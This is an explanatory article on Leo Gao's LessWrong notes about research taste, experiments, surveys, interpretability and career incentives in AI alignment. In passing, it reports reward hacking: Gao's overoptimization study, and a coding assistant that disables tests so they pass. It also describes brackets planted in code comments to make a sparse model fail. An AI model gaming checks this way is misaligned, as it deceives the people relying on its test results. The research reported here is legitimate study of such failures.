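# Leo Gao's LessWrong quick takes on research taste and AI alignment

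## Who Leo Gao is and what the quick takes are

Leo Gao is a machine-learning researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Gao works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Since 24 May 2022, Gao has also kept a page of short, lightly edited notes on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence where many alignment researchers read one another's work. The forum calls such notes quick takes, or shortform. Gao's subjects include food preservatives and Soviet dissidents, but a large share of the notes are about how to do research, how to choose what to research, and how to tell whether a plan for aligning AI could work.

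Gao repeatedly says that direction (what one works on) often matters more than execution (how well one carries it out), that most surprising results are bugs, and that career incentives draw researchers towards safe, repeatable papers. Gao also thinks that alignment plans often hide an unexplained leap from the situations a model trained on to situations it has never met. In other notes, Gao worries about how little time there might be once AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement.

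### Research career

Gao co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that formed online in 2020 to build openly available language models. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions on enormous amounts of text. Few public collections of text were then large and varied enough to train one. At the end of 2020, Gao and colleagues released the Pile, a collection of 825 gibibytes of mostly English text from 22 sources.

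Gao then moved to OpenAI in about 2021. In a 2026 quick take, Gao, still an employee, counted the years to a fifth anniversary there and recalled once seeing the company as "a far away citadel in a different universe".

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which Gao wrote with John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, studies what happens in reinforcement learning (RL) when a model is optimised hard against a stand-in for human judgment. In RL, a model produces outputs and training strengthens whatever scores well. For conversation, the score often comes from such a stand-in, called a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large "gold" reward model in place of the human judge. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, then optimised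 against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

The gold score rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the model it started from, a measure of how far the outputs have drifted. The results fitted two simple curves, the first for best-of-*n* sampling (generate *n* answers, keep the one the proxy likes most) and the second for RL:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

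R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it, with values fitted separately for each method. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-*n* and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for RL. Beyond the peak, the proxy score can keep rising while the gold judge's score falls. Larger proxies produced more real improvement before the decline.

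This is a measured case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Gao describes a more everyday case in a quick take, where a coding assistant that is supposed to make the tests pass makes a change that disables them. One proposed explanation for why the gold score starts to fall is that the proxy's errors are unrelated to true quality but occasionally enormous, so selecting hard for a high proxy score ends up picking out errors. In a later comment on that idea, Gao thought it much more likely that the errors are related to what people care about.

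Gao moved from rewards to interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. *On optimism for interpretability*, a blog post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes these workings in terms of "features", which represent concepts inside a model, and "circuits", which combine features into algorithms. One tool for finding features, the sparse autoencoder, takes the list of numbers active at some point inside a model, converts it into a far longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from the few nonzero entries. If this works, researchers hope that each nonzero entry stands for one recognisable concept. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI enforced the zeros directly by keeping only the *k* largest entries, and trained an autoencoder with 16 million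 entries on GPT-4.

Gao's comments from that period are technical and frank about the method's faults. When researchers elsewhere published a version that lets the number of active entries vary, Gao welcomed it as a fix for one of the biggest flaws of the *k*-largest rule, since there is no good reason for every word to need the same number of concepts. When asked whether features come in opposed pairs, Gao replied that in an autoencoder of about 256,000 features, only 286 had another feature pointing in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine similarity below −0.9).

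In one quick take, Gao wrote that he suspected sparse features might be "fundamentally the wrong thing" to aim for, because as autoencoders grow, one concept splits across several features, or a specific feature absorbs cases that belong to a general one. Sparse circuits seemed to him a better target. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) takes this approach, using small language models whose weights are mostly zero so that a person can trace how they do a simple task.

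### Baselines, alignment and personas

Gao writes for people who already know the field, so some of his terms need explaining. A machine learning experiment usually involves building or changing a model in a new way and measuring the difference. The measurement means little without a baseline, which is the existing method that researchers compare the new technique against. A poor baseline can make almost any technique look good.

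Gao raised a case of this in a comment on another team's autoencoders. A common test replaces a model's internal numbers with the autoencoder's reconstruction and asks how much of the model's performance survives. Performance here means loss, the average error in predicting text, so lower is better. The score is

share recovered = (L_zero − L_new) / (L_zero − L_original)

where L_zero is the loss after setting the internal numbers to zero, L_new the loss with the reconstruction, and L_original the loss of the untouched model. Suppose, to make up some figures, that these are 12, 3 and 2. The autoencoder then recovers 90 per cent, which sounds like near-success. But zeroing wrecks the model, so the scale begins at gibberish, and a loss of 3 may be what a far weaker model achieves unaided. Gao guessed that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would "recover" 90 per cent of GPT-4 on this measure while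 explaining only a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 can do. A more natural yardstick, Gao suggested, would be the loss expressed as wasted computing power.

"Alignment" covers work of very different ambition, and readers have to work out which kind is meant each time the word appears. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that studies "intent alignment", which means training models to understand what users are asking for, act on it within safety limits, check what they did and report their limitations honestly. Researchers can test all of that on today's products. Gao's notes are more often about systems that outperform people at nearly everything, including alignment research. Gao has written that the scientific groundwork for aligning those systems would look very different from most safety work at the labs.

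The assistant persona belongs to both. A model trained only to predict text can continue a villain's speech as readily as a doctor's advice. Developers therefore train it to play one helpful character, such as Claude or ChatGPT, and users talk to that character. Gao calls it one of the miracles of AI that this mostly works. He returns in his notes to the question of whether the character still controls the model's behavior when RL adds skills that no such character had in the training text.

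### The page and its readers

A quick take is technically a comment under a special post, which each user can have for this purpose. On the Effective Altruism Forum, which runs on the same software as LessWrong, a notice at the top of these pages gives the rule. On Aaron Bergman's page, for example, only Bergman can create top-level comments, which also appear in a common feed. Other users can reply to them. Gao posts as leogao and writes nearly always in lower case. By August 2026, Gao's page had grown to nearly two million characters including replies, or roughly 300,000 words.

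Readers have mostly agreed with the notes on research craft. One person, half a year into learning machine learning, vouched for almost all of Gao's list of lessons from research in the field and added some personal mistakes, including wiring an attention mechanism badly and concluding that attention does little. Readers have disagreed more with the alignment notes. When Gao asked why anyone should think about model welfare (whether AI systems have interests that count morally) before far more powerful AI arrives, at least half a dozen people answered, all in favour of doing so. Gao also argued that people who warn of human extinction from AI should accept the comparison with earlier prophets of doom and then show why this case differs. One reader began a reply with "This all seems wrongheaded to me", and another thought the credentials of those giving the warnings put them closer to the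 people who feared nuclear war.

Gao has acted on some of the quick takes. In one, Gao asked whether alignment researchers would find grants of around $10,000 useful if applying took fifteen minutes and the only reporting were a half-hour call three months later. Gao now runs this programme and takes a few minutes to decide on each application.

The replies also contain details that help prevent a note from being misread. At NeurIPS, a large yearly machine-learning conference, Gao stopped people in the hall and asked whether they knew what "AGI" stands for (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of task). Of 38 respondents, 24 (63 per cent) could say, and Gao concluded that "we live in a bubble". Only when questioned did Gao explain that the survey deliberately asked what the letters stand for, not what the idea means, and that it left out two people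 who said yes but walked off before giving an answer. When someone objected that some attendees might know the idea in another language, Gao replied that nearly all the literature is in English and offered to test the point next time.

Even so, 38 people is a small sample. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 77 per cent, which is enough to show that many attendees did not know the term but not enough to detect a modest change from one year to the next. Gao made the same point in another note about surveying people on AGI, saying that a survey needs about 400 people in each year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of ten percentage points. The textbook formula gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.1², or 392, when answers are split nearly evenly. Gao came away "a lot more bearish on vibes in general".

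### How firmly Gao holds these views

Many of the notes begin with a label such as "hypothesis", "theory" or "spicy take". Gao describes one note, on how human intelligence varies, as the half-baked thoughts of a sleep-deprived, jet-lagged mind. Quoting such notes as Gao's considered position would be wrong. The labels also don't show precisely how much Gao doubts a claim because, as Gao has explained, piling up caveats easily makes people feel they have accounted for all the uncertainty when they have only mentioned it.

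In some notes, Gao reasons from premises that are not Gao's own. A long note on how AGI might arrive soon combines the views of people who build AI systems with those of people who worry about them. Gao says the scenario it describes is not the one that usually comes to mind. Gao also sometimes makes a broad claim and then narrows it in the thread. Gao wrote that "prosaic" alignment is probably bad for the world until very late in AI's development. When asked for a definition, Gao said the word meant most work that literally makes the next model safer, but made an exception for stopping rivals from copying a model's written reasoning.

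Gao's opinions have also changed with the technology. In an older note, Gao complains that a chatbot that goes badly wrong once in ten queries saves hardly any work, because the user still has to check everything. In later notes, Gao says coding agents have taken over the endless repair of broken research software, and describes the change as life-altering. Both views were presumably accurate when Gao wrote them, but citing the older one today would misrepresent what Gao thinks of AI tools.

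Gao does, however, post some views in order to be held to account for them. By May 2025, Gao had given a 40 per cent chance to an "AI winter" or other slowdown in which expectations for AGI would jump from three years to fifty, and had said that such a slump would only moderately change a personal forecast of ten to fifteen years. Gao stressed that the 40 per cent was "completely made up", but called the post "a regular reminder of my beliefs", made because it seemed good to have a record. Repetition is a better sign of conviction than tone. For example, Gao objects to unexplained leaps in alignment plans and, in a second note, discusses why researchers find them so tempting. That objection is therefore safer to attribute to Gao than a theory that appears only once.

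## Running experiments and understanding the results

In one quick take, Gao proposes that much of doing a job well is being willing to spend a huge amount of time absorbing context. That means reading, talking to people, checking the reasoning behind claims that others accept, looking at related work and memorising the rough size of important numbers. He writes that someone who absorbs ten times as much context as a colleague can become so much more effective that it looks "almost like magic". Memorising numbers helps with experiments because a researcher who knows roughly what error a model of a certain size should reach will notice when a training run does suspiciously well.

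Gao reckons that reading only the summary or headline works about half the time. The other half of the time, there is an important caveat or a huge simplifying assumption, or the whole claim is nonsense, and readers can't tell whether this is the case without reading further.

One reader replied that a boss may get angry with you for reading on once the headline seems to have given the answer. Another described a newer temptation to let a language model both absorb the context and do the task. That feels productive at first, but the reader wrote that the feelings switch after a day or so, when people who left the work to the model feel lost in what it built and those who did the learning know how to proceed. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that people skip the reading because it takes effort on the first day and the benefit comes later.

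Nobody can investigate everything that confuses them, though. Gao calls how willing you are to gloss over confusing things a "life hyperparameter", after the machine-learning term for a value that people choose before training begins, and he treats it as a setting each researcher has to tune. For example, if you change some code and it seems to work, but a warning appears from an unrelated part of the program, you can find out exactly why or ignore it.

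Gao gives three reasons to investigate almost everything you don't understand. First, confusion is evidence that your picture of the world is wrong somewhere, and ignoring it delays the correction. Second, in some fields a small oddity is often a sign of a much bigger problem, and many machine-learning bugs make results only slightly weird. Third, if you understand how a tool works one level down, you don't have to keep guessing how it will behave.

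There are also reasons to leave more things unexplained. A researcher can easily spend days on minor details that could wait until they are needed, when the big picture matters more. In some fields nobody knows why anything happens, so a person who insists on knowing will never get started. A confusing claim in a paper may become clear a page later.

Gao suggests going down a rabbit hole now and then and seeing how worthwhile it was, but doesn't recommend a single value. A reader suggested going through a text several times without trying to understand it all at once. Gao liked this for reading, where an extra pass takes little effort, but thought it worked less well for debugging and experiments.

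### Bugs, baselines and broken tools

Gao thinks researchers should gloss over very little when a result is surprising. His list of research lessons begins with the rule that a shocking result in your own experiment is 80 per cent likely to be a bug until you show otherwise. The figure is a rule of thumb, but some invented numbers show how it could arise. Suppose that out of every hundred experiments, two find a real and startling effect, and eight contain a bug that produces an equally startling number. Eight of the ten startling results are then bugs. If a careful search finds three-quarters of the bugs, two remain alongside the two real effects, so a result that survives the search still has only a 50 per cent chance of being real. Gao also warns that a hidden bug may remain after you think you have ruled them out.

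Such errors are hard to see because a wrongly built network will usually still train. The learner who vouched for most of Gao's list had loaded models from the wrong checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). They had also kept accidentally resetting the memory that a recurrent network carries from one step to the next, and so had been training an ordinary network "with a funky hat on". They had made many off-by-one errors in predicting the next word, which can make a model look better than it is. If the code shifts the answers by one place, the word that the model has to predict may already be in its input, and the error drops almost to nothing.

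Even a result free of bugs can be worth little. Gao thinks most techniques that sound plausible don't work, and that most techniques look good only because the researcher chose a weak baseline. A researcher can easily end up with a weak baseline by spending weeks adjusting the new method and then running the old one once with its default settings. But Gao adds that a good idea can take many tries before it works. A failed run is therefore weak evidence against an idea, and Gao's list has no rule for when to give up on one.

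This is partly why Gao values fast feedback so much. Five attempts take more than a month if each run takes a week, but fit into a day if each takes an hour. He thinks most people have no intuition about their hardware and write horribly inefficient code, and that even a little knowledge of the hardware prevents the obvious mistakes. He also expects any long enough project to have a bug that invalidates weeks or months of work. Careful testing helps but slows everything down, and he says he doesn't know the right balance between speed and care.

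Broken tools slow research down too. Gao used to think that only beginners had this problem and that experienced researchers spent their days on real research. He now thinks that anyone doing new work will always spend most of their time fixing stupid things, and that the problems grow with the researcher's ambitions. A beginner struggles to install CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia's chips, while an experienced researcher works out why hundreds of lines of distributed training code have locked up, or why a number has become undefined halfway through a run. A commenter with decades in research said the same is true across science and engineering, because work at the edge of a technology depends on tools that are nearly as new, and those never work without fiddling.

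People who see a bug as an interruption tend to search for the error message and run whatever command comes up. Gao thinks this is often the right first move, since it doesn't break your concentration, but that it's a mistake to keep doing it for too long. At some point you have to stop and read the code until you understand the bug, and Gao found this easier after he began to regard debugging as the job itself. He doesn't say how many fixes should fail before you switch. Going by his description, a reasonable sign is that you are trying commands without any idea why they might work.

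One answer in the thread argued against leaving the repairs to engineers so that researchers can think, because the field needs far more fixing than thinking and it is hard to explain a task fully. Good engineers also want to see promising results before they join a project, but someone has to do the engineering to get those results. The note is from before coding agents took over much of Gao's own repair work, so its estimate of where the time goes is probably more out of date than its advice on when to dig deeper.

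### How many experiments, and how many people

When Gao was new to research, he thought it seemed wasteful to run an experiment that wouldn't appear in the paper. He now runs experiments mainly to convince himself that a claim is true, and thinks it reasonable to run 20 for every one in the paper. Making the final figures is easy compared with finding something that is true and not obvious.

The ratio carries a risk that Gao doesn't discuss in that note. If a researcher tests 20 unrelated false ideas, and each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to succeed, the probability of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A paper reporting only that success would probably not replicate. The advice is sound if the other 19 experiments try to disprove the same claim, as researchers should do to convince themselves.

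Gao's survey at the NeurIPS conference shows how much evidence even a simple claim can need. In late 2024, Gao's friends disagreed about how much of a bubble they lived in, and he claimed that even at NeurIPS, half the people wouldn't know what AGI is (Gao, 2026, *My hobby*). He then ran the survey, telling strangers that he was settling a bet, and one person who didn't know the answer guessed "Amazon general intelligence".

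The share who knew what the letters stand for is *p* = 24/38 = 0.632. If the 38 were a random sample, the standard error (roughly, how far a sample's share typically falls from the true one) would be

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.632 × 0.368/38) = 0.078

or about 8 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives the usual 95 per cent interval, here about 48 to 78 per cent. The slightly different 47 to 77 in the previous section comes from Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for small samples.

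Both intervals contain 50 per cent, so Gao's guess of half is still compatible with the answers and the survey didn't settle the bet. The answers are strong evidence against the expectation of one reader, who would have been surprised by anything below 95 per cent. The intervals don't account for bias in who was walking through the hall and willing to stop.

Detecting a change between two years is harder, because both years' figures are uncertain. Suppose Gao surveys *n* people each year and the true share rises by δ. When the share is near one half, each year's figure has a variance of about 0.25/n. The variances add, so the difference between the years has a standard error of

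SE = √(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n)

To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, Gao should announce a change only when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 SE. To catch a real change 80 per cent of the time, δ has to lie a further 0.84 SE above that threshold, since 80 per cent of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. So

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.5/n)

n = 2.8² × 0.5/δ²

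For a change of ten points, δ is 0.1 and *n* is 392, which Gao rounds to 400 people per year. Detecting a five-point change takes four times as many people, about 1,570. With ten people a year, roughly the size of an anecdote, Gao would detect a real ten-point rise about 7 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than he would get a false alarm if nothing had changed.

Gao repeated the survey at NeurIPS 2025 with 115 people, which makes the estimate for 2025 more precise. But the first year's survey had only 38 people, so the share would have to change by about 26 percentage points for a comparison between the two years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

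One reader objected that nobody needs a survey to know that ChatGPT became famous after its release. Gao agreed that very large changes are visible without a survey, but said the warning was about smaller ones, such as a rise from 50 to 75 per cent.

Gao's paid polls of the American public had larger samples, of 200 to 500 people according to a comment under *My hobby*. The share who thought superhuman AI would ever be possible rose from 25 per cent in mid-2025 to 35 per cent about half a year later. That rise is 2.2 standard errors with 200 people in each poll and 3.5 with 500, so it passes the threshold either way, though weighting the samples to resemble the population adds some noise. With 200 people in each poll, a real rise of that size would pass the threshold only about 60 per cent of the time.

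A larger sample doesn't remove the effect of a survey question's wording. When Gao asked whether the world would be better if everyone could work on whatever they liked and still live well, with robots doing the rest, 51 per cent were in favour. Support fell to 38 per cent when the goods came from magic instead of robots. Gao then tried a third version, in which everyone earned ten times as much. It got 39 per cent, and Gao was still confused about what to conclude.

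### The bracket-counting circuit

Surveys treat people as black boxes. Researchers can study the inner workings of a language model if it is small enough, and Gao says one result of doing so surprised him and that he would never have arrived at it just by thinking about the model.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained sparse models on Python code. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. One of their 20 test tasks was to close a list, which takes one closing bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested inside another.

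The researchers looked for the part of the model that does this by searching for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average value. When they instead disabled only those components in the full model, performance collapsed. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary "dense" model that predicts text equally well. A researcher then needed roughly a day to work out what a circuit does.

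The bracket circuit has three steps:

1. Each opening bracket switches on a detector.
2. An attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier words and symbols, takes the average of that detector over everything so far. The average serves as the model's measure of nesting depth.
3. A second attention head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If it is, the model writes two closing brackets, and otherwise one.

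Averaging is a weakness because it makes the depth signal depend on the length of the list as well as on the nesting. With *k* opening brackets among *n* symbols, the signal is proportional to *k/n*. In a context of ten symbols with a threshold of 0.15, one opening bracket gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model closes both kinds of list correctly. If the nested list grows to 20 symbols, its two brackets give 0.1, the same signal as the flat list, and the model closes only one bracket. The actual model failed this way on long nested lists, and its errors tracked the strength of the depth signal.

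The same account predicts that stray opening brackets in a code comment will raise the average and cause the opposite mistake. Gao and colleagues used such a comment to make the model end a flat list with two closing brackets.

A reader of Gao's thread worried that the circuit might leave out some of the real computation, because the team had kept whatever helped the model give the right answer and discarded parts that push towards the wrong one. This is a fair objection to calling the circuit complete, but a weaker one to the long-list attack, which works on the whole model.

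The paper claims that the long-list attack "generalizes to similarly capable dense models". In the thread, Gao wrote that he had run it on one ordinary, dense model, which gave the correct answer a probability of 0.25 when the list had 63 elements. He had got the result about an hour earlier, and the number was not yet in the paper. If the probability is split between the two possible endings, guessing would give 0.5, so the model was leaning towards the wrong answer.

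That shows that the models share a weakness, but not yet that they share a mechanism. Gao suspects that the sparse model fails because very long nested rows hardly occur in its training data, and a dense model trained on similar data could fail on them for different internal reasons. Trying the stray brackets on the dense model would be a better test, since a model that doesn't average is less likely to fail on both.

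### Digging deep or testing fast

Other advice to new researchers puts speed first. One writer advising people entering AI safety says that empirical machine learning is now less about principled understanding than about testing many ideas quickly, and that the less effort it takes to rule out an idea, the more ideas you can try. Another LessWrong contributor urges newcomers to "touch reality" as soon as possible by running a test that could show they're wrong. That contributor once lost a month to a network design that followed the tree structure of sentences. Most of that month went to tidying code, when a small trial might have shown that the idea was bad.

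Gao agrees with much of this. He wants rapid feedback and distrusts published results, and in *My hobby* he writes that there is no need to speculate about things you can test. You can run 20 experiments for each one you publish only if most of them take little time and compute.

They differ more over reading. The career adviser aims to get what is useful from a paper in 10 to 15 minutes and usually stops after the first few passes, on the grounds that more than 99 per cent of papers won't last. Gao also thinks most papers are terrible, but he warns that the summary misleads half the time. Both can be right if you skim papers to decide which matter, then carefully read the ones you intend to build on. Even careful reading has limits. The contributor who lost a month to tree-shaped networks also joined a project that spent several months on Bayesian neural networks, which are meant to estimate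 their own uncertainty, because impressive papers had recommended them. A colleague later found that many of the methods failed on four-dimensional toy problems, which a quick trial at the start would have revealed but more reading probably wouldn't have.

Small trials can also mislead. One commenter argued that improvements on toy problems often vanish on real ones, and advised spending almost no time on toy problems when testing a new method. Bracket counting is a toy problem too, and Gao and colleagues say it is uncertain how their approach would scale to complex behaviour in more capable models.

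The long-list attack is Gao's best example of the benefits of understanding, but it is weaker evidence against fast testing than it seems. He says he wouldn't have found it by thinking about the model, but someone testing quickly would also have run experiments. List length is an obvious thing to vary, and a quick run over different lengths might have exposed the failure without any circuit analysis. It wouldn't have explained the failure or suggested hiding brackets in a comment. The explanation took a day of analysis and a sparse model, which needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability. That much effort makes sense when one explanation yields many predictions, or when an unexplained fault could ruin months of later work. It makes much less sense for a stray warning in code that you will delete next week.

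A commenter on Gao's note about confusion proposed a simpler rule, which is to work on the problem you actually want to solve and learn slightly more each time than it requires. For example, someone setting up a simple server would also read about the underlying network protocols. The commenter thought a person with perfect control over their motivation could do better, but hadn't found a better method for anyone else.

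## Choosing a research direction under the field's incentives

Learning slightly more than your problem requires helps only if the problem was worth solving. In his list of research lessons, Gao claims that most well-executed research is still useless because it went in the wrong direction. In a separate quick take, he writes that success requires execution, but that direction separates "merely impressive and truly great accomplishment".

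He adds that getting better at execution can improve your choice of direction, because you can take on work that others dismiss as impossible. One commenter pointed out that good execution also lets you quickly test whether a direction is any good. Another compared execution to computing power and direction to discernment, and guessed that success is at most the product of the two. A third doubted that the relationship is simple, since people differ in which of the two they lack.

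If success were a simple product, doubling either factor would help equally. Gao puts direction first because research impact is "super super long tailed", meaning that a few projects account for most of the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 out of 100 projects are worth one unit each and the other is worth 1,000. Doubling the value of all 99 ordinary projects through better execution would raise the total by 9 per cent, while turning just one of them into a second 1,000-unit project would raise it by 91 per cent.

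That arithmetic shows why the rare projects matter, but not that anyone can pick them in advance. If projects end up in the tail by luck, thinking hard about direction won't help much. So Gao's case also depends on some people being better than others at telling which directions will work. He believes this but gives no data for it.

Gao says it's really not worth doing research if you aren't aiming for the long tail. For people early in their careers, he means this as an eventual aim. He thinks they should probably choose work that motivates them and teaches them a lot over something "maximally important" that they don't yet have the skills to do well.

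### Budgeting risk

Gao's note on ambitious projects helps explain why skill might have to come first. He suggests that every big project has a risk budget, which might be a 10 per cent chance of failure for incremental work and 90 per cent for an attempt at a huge advance. A project can fail because its direction is a dead end, but also because the code is too hard to write or runs too slowly, or because nobody fixes a problem that was solvable in principle. In Gao's view, a good researcher removes as much of the unnecessary risk from these practical problems as possible and uses the whole budget on the important bets.

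Take a project that succeeds only if the direction is right, the code works, the code runs fast enough and a collaborator delivers their part. If these are independent, the chance of success is

P = p_direction × p_code × p_speed × p_collaborator

Suppose two researchers will each accept up to a 90 per cent chance of failure, so P has to be at least 0.1. The first has a 70 per cent chance of getting through each of the three practical steps, or 0.7³ = 0.34 for all three, and so needs a direction with at least a 29 per cent chance of being right. The second, a better engineer, has a 95 per cent chance at each step, or 0.86 overall, and needs only a 12 per cent chance of the direction being right. The second researcher can therefore pursue some less likely directions that the first has to turn down.

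Even the second researcher's small risks add up to a 14 per cent chance of failing at one of the practical steps. That already exceeds the 10 per cent allowed for incremental work, before counting any doubt about the direction.

The independence assumption makes the estimate too low in some ways and too high in others. A weak engineer who can't write the code probably can't make it fast either, and when failures tend to occur together, the chance of avoiding them all is higher than the product suggests. But a strange new direction also tends to be harder to implement, which makes the chance of achieving both lower. One reader of another note thinks an idea is less likely to be original if an existing software library makes it easy to build.

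Taste affects the p_direction term in the formula. Gao says that even the best researchers can't know in advance that a direction will work, but that someone who picks good directions 10 per cent of the time can do far more than someone who does so 0.1 per cent of the time. Over 20 attempts, the first person has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one good direction, compared with 2 per cent for the second.

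Delegating a step reduces the risk only if you can tell that the other person will succeed. Gao says this requires either that they have a very clear track record or that you have enough skill to judge them. If you could do the job yourself, even slowly, you can budget less for it, because you could take over if they failed.

The order of the steps matters too. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Jacob Steinhardt treats a project as a set of tasks that each take some time and may fail. Many tasks can be ordered in too many ways to compare one by one, so he converts each task's chance of failure into a rate. For example, a 30-minute task with a 15 per cent chance of failing has about a 0.5 per cent chance of failing each minute.

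Suppose task A takes time t_A and succeeds with probability p_A, and likewise for B, and you stop as soon as one fails. Doing A first takes t_A + p_A·t_B on average, and doing B first takes t_B + p_B·t_A. A little algebra shows that A should come first when

(1 − p_A)/t_A > (1 − p_B)/t_B

Starting with the task that has the higher chance of failure per unit of time saves time on average. Suppose a two-week test of the direction fails 70 per cent of the time and a six-week engineering job fails 10 per cent of the time. Testing first takes 3.8 weeks on average, and building first takes 7.8. The project succeeds 27 per cent of the time in either order, but testing first leaves an average of four more weeks for the next idea.

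### Niches and academic careers

A researcher whose career depends on publishing many papers has good reason to avoid this risk. Gao says that settling into a niche makes papers faster to produce. You already know the field, have working baseline code, and know the easiest way to get enough results for an acceptable paper. You can also teach this method to your students, who then finish their PhDs faster and more reliably.

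Gao thinks this lowers the scientific value of the work, and especially the chance of a big breakthrough. Big advances take risky bets and often don't look like anything done before. Closer to the frontier, researchers have to build basic infrastructure, explore dead ends and change direction, without knowing when they will have a publishable result. He suggests that people less tied to academic incentives should think carefully about the trade-off, though he isn't sure he fully endorses the hypothesis.

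One reader thought the effect was even stronger in laboratory sciences, where researchers get locked into particular tools and supplies. The same reader expected AI coding assistance to make neglected ideas easier to pursue in fields that depend on programming. Gao's later notes on coding agents give this prediction some support. If an agent can write and repair the baseline code, researchers who already have it have less of an advantage, though knowing the field still helps.

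Other readers defended specialists. One agreed that academia rewards long-term specialisation too much, but thought that effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, undervalues it. They reasoned that a community with many generalists gains little from another one and a lot from someone with a skill that is hard to acquire. Another argued that a researcher who is above average, but not far above, may be right to stay in a niche. Gao's note on risk partly supports these readers, since a person with a low chance of success at every practical step can't reasonably take on many long shots.

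An independent alignment researcher said they had considered moving into an area with existing infrastructure and many collaborators, which would have brought steadier funding and made it easier to get a job at an organisation. They decided against it because enough people were already doing that, and hoped grantmakers would take their lower output into account.

Gao is harsher about academia as a whole. His ideal researcher gives up money, status and power for the freedom to study something nobody else cares about, such as ants or abstract mathematical objects. He thinks academics make this sacrifice only to end up in another contest for money, status and power, with lower stakes and pettier players. He asks why someone who ends up writing papers that don't replicate shouldn't be equally useless in industry for far more pay.

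A PhD student replied that they see the bad incentives and basically ignore them. They said academia would take years to throw them out, which is long enough to do obviously excellent work if they have the ability, and they thought that would be enough to stay. They guessed that the bottom 60 per cent or so play status games but wouldn't have contributed much anyway. Someone else answered that the people who ignore incentives are the ones who don't need them, and that a well-designed system would get useful work out of the rest. A commenter with experience of mathematics put the bar for "obviously excellent" at the top tenth of graduate students or higher, so most students couldn't follow the advice.

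Another reader blamed the shortage of professorships, arguing that because far more people want these jobs than can get them, they have to impress everyone around them until they get tenure, and those who enjoy competing are more likely to last that long. One suggestion was to give up a little status for more freedom by working at a slightly lower-ranked research university, where there is less pressure to publish and colleagues elsewhere will still read good work.

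One commenter named mathematics, physics, theoretical computer science and palaeontology among the fields that mostly reward deep work. But they also estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of academics work in healthy fields, and listed machine learning, Gao's own field, among those where most research may be noise or worse. They therefore accepted most of Gao's complaint, at least about machine learning.

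The reply that most undermines Gao's ideal came from someone who had done all their research outside academia and formal organisations. They seemed to fit Gao's description, but on reflection thought they had pursued prestige as much as anyone, through an unusual strategy that happened to work. If that is common, researchers who leave academia still seek status, but from different people, and a forum like LessWrong has its own ways of giving it.

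### Incentives in AI safety

Gao once wrote a short dialogue, which he called "a complete unapologetic strawman", about someone who wants to do as much good as possible and decides to work on malaria. Saving lives is expensive and indirect, so this person starts giving people malaria instead, which is cheaper, more technically interesting and has much tighter feedback loops. They might work on saving people from malaria one day, if it gets big enough.

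Gao doesn't say whom he is mocking, but he most likely means people who were drawn to AI by its dangers and ended up doing capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. He has written elsewhere that it would be really bad to rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before knowing how to make it safe. The joke also limits his advice about fast feedback, since quick results help you make progress on a problem but are a poor reason to choose it.

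In another quick take, Gao says he finds it funny that he knows people who hold each of these positions:

| | International coordination seems hopeless | International coordination seems possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Works on capabilities** | Build superintelligence before the bad guys do | Build it before governments ban it |
| **Works on safety** | Solve the technical problem before it kills everyone | Work on regulation and policy before it kills everyone |

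People can justify either job whether they feel hope or despair about coordination, so their view of coordination may have had little to do with their choice of work. But the table doesn't show how many people are in each box, so despair could still make capabilities work much more likely, even if Gao knows a few exceptions.

Readers suggested other motives. One proposed glory, meaning work with the most competent people alive on the hardest problems in exchange for money, fame and power. Another thought that people look for meaning, and that a tragic hero who fails to build safe AI finds more of it than a policy advocate who fails at something everyone knew was impossible. A third said that some of the work is simply fun, and that they had done machine learning without pay or publication long before AI was such a big deal.

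Money also affects which kind of safety research people choose. In a thread on *Dan Braun's Shortform* on LessWrong, a commenter expected that one researcher could earn more than ten times as much by joining a lab and doing less ambitious safety research. But ambitious work does get funding. In the same thread, someone at the funder Coefficient Giving gave a rough count of about $40 million in grants over the previous year to people using mathematical methods to seek stronger guarantees of safety.

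Outsiders will find it harder to establish whether labs steer their safety teams towards commercially useful work. A LessWrong commenter claimed that most labs' safety teams mainly make AI less frightening to the public and reduce the kinds of disobedience that make models less useful. Someone replied that this was very false of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and fairly false of OpenAI, and that labs have an obvious commercial reason to prevent an AI from helping with bioterrorism. The first commenter answered that Gao had recently said OpenAI heavily favours safety work that also increases capabilities.

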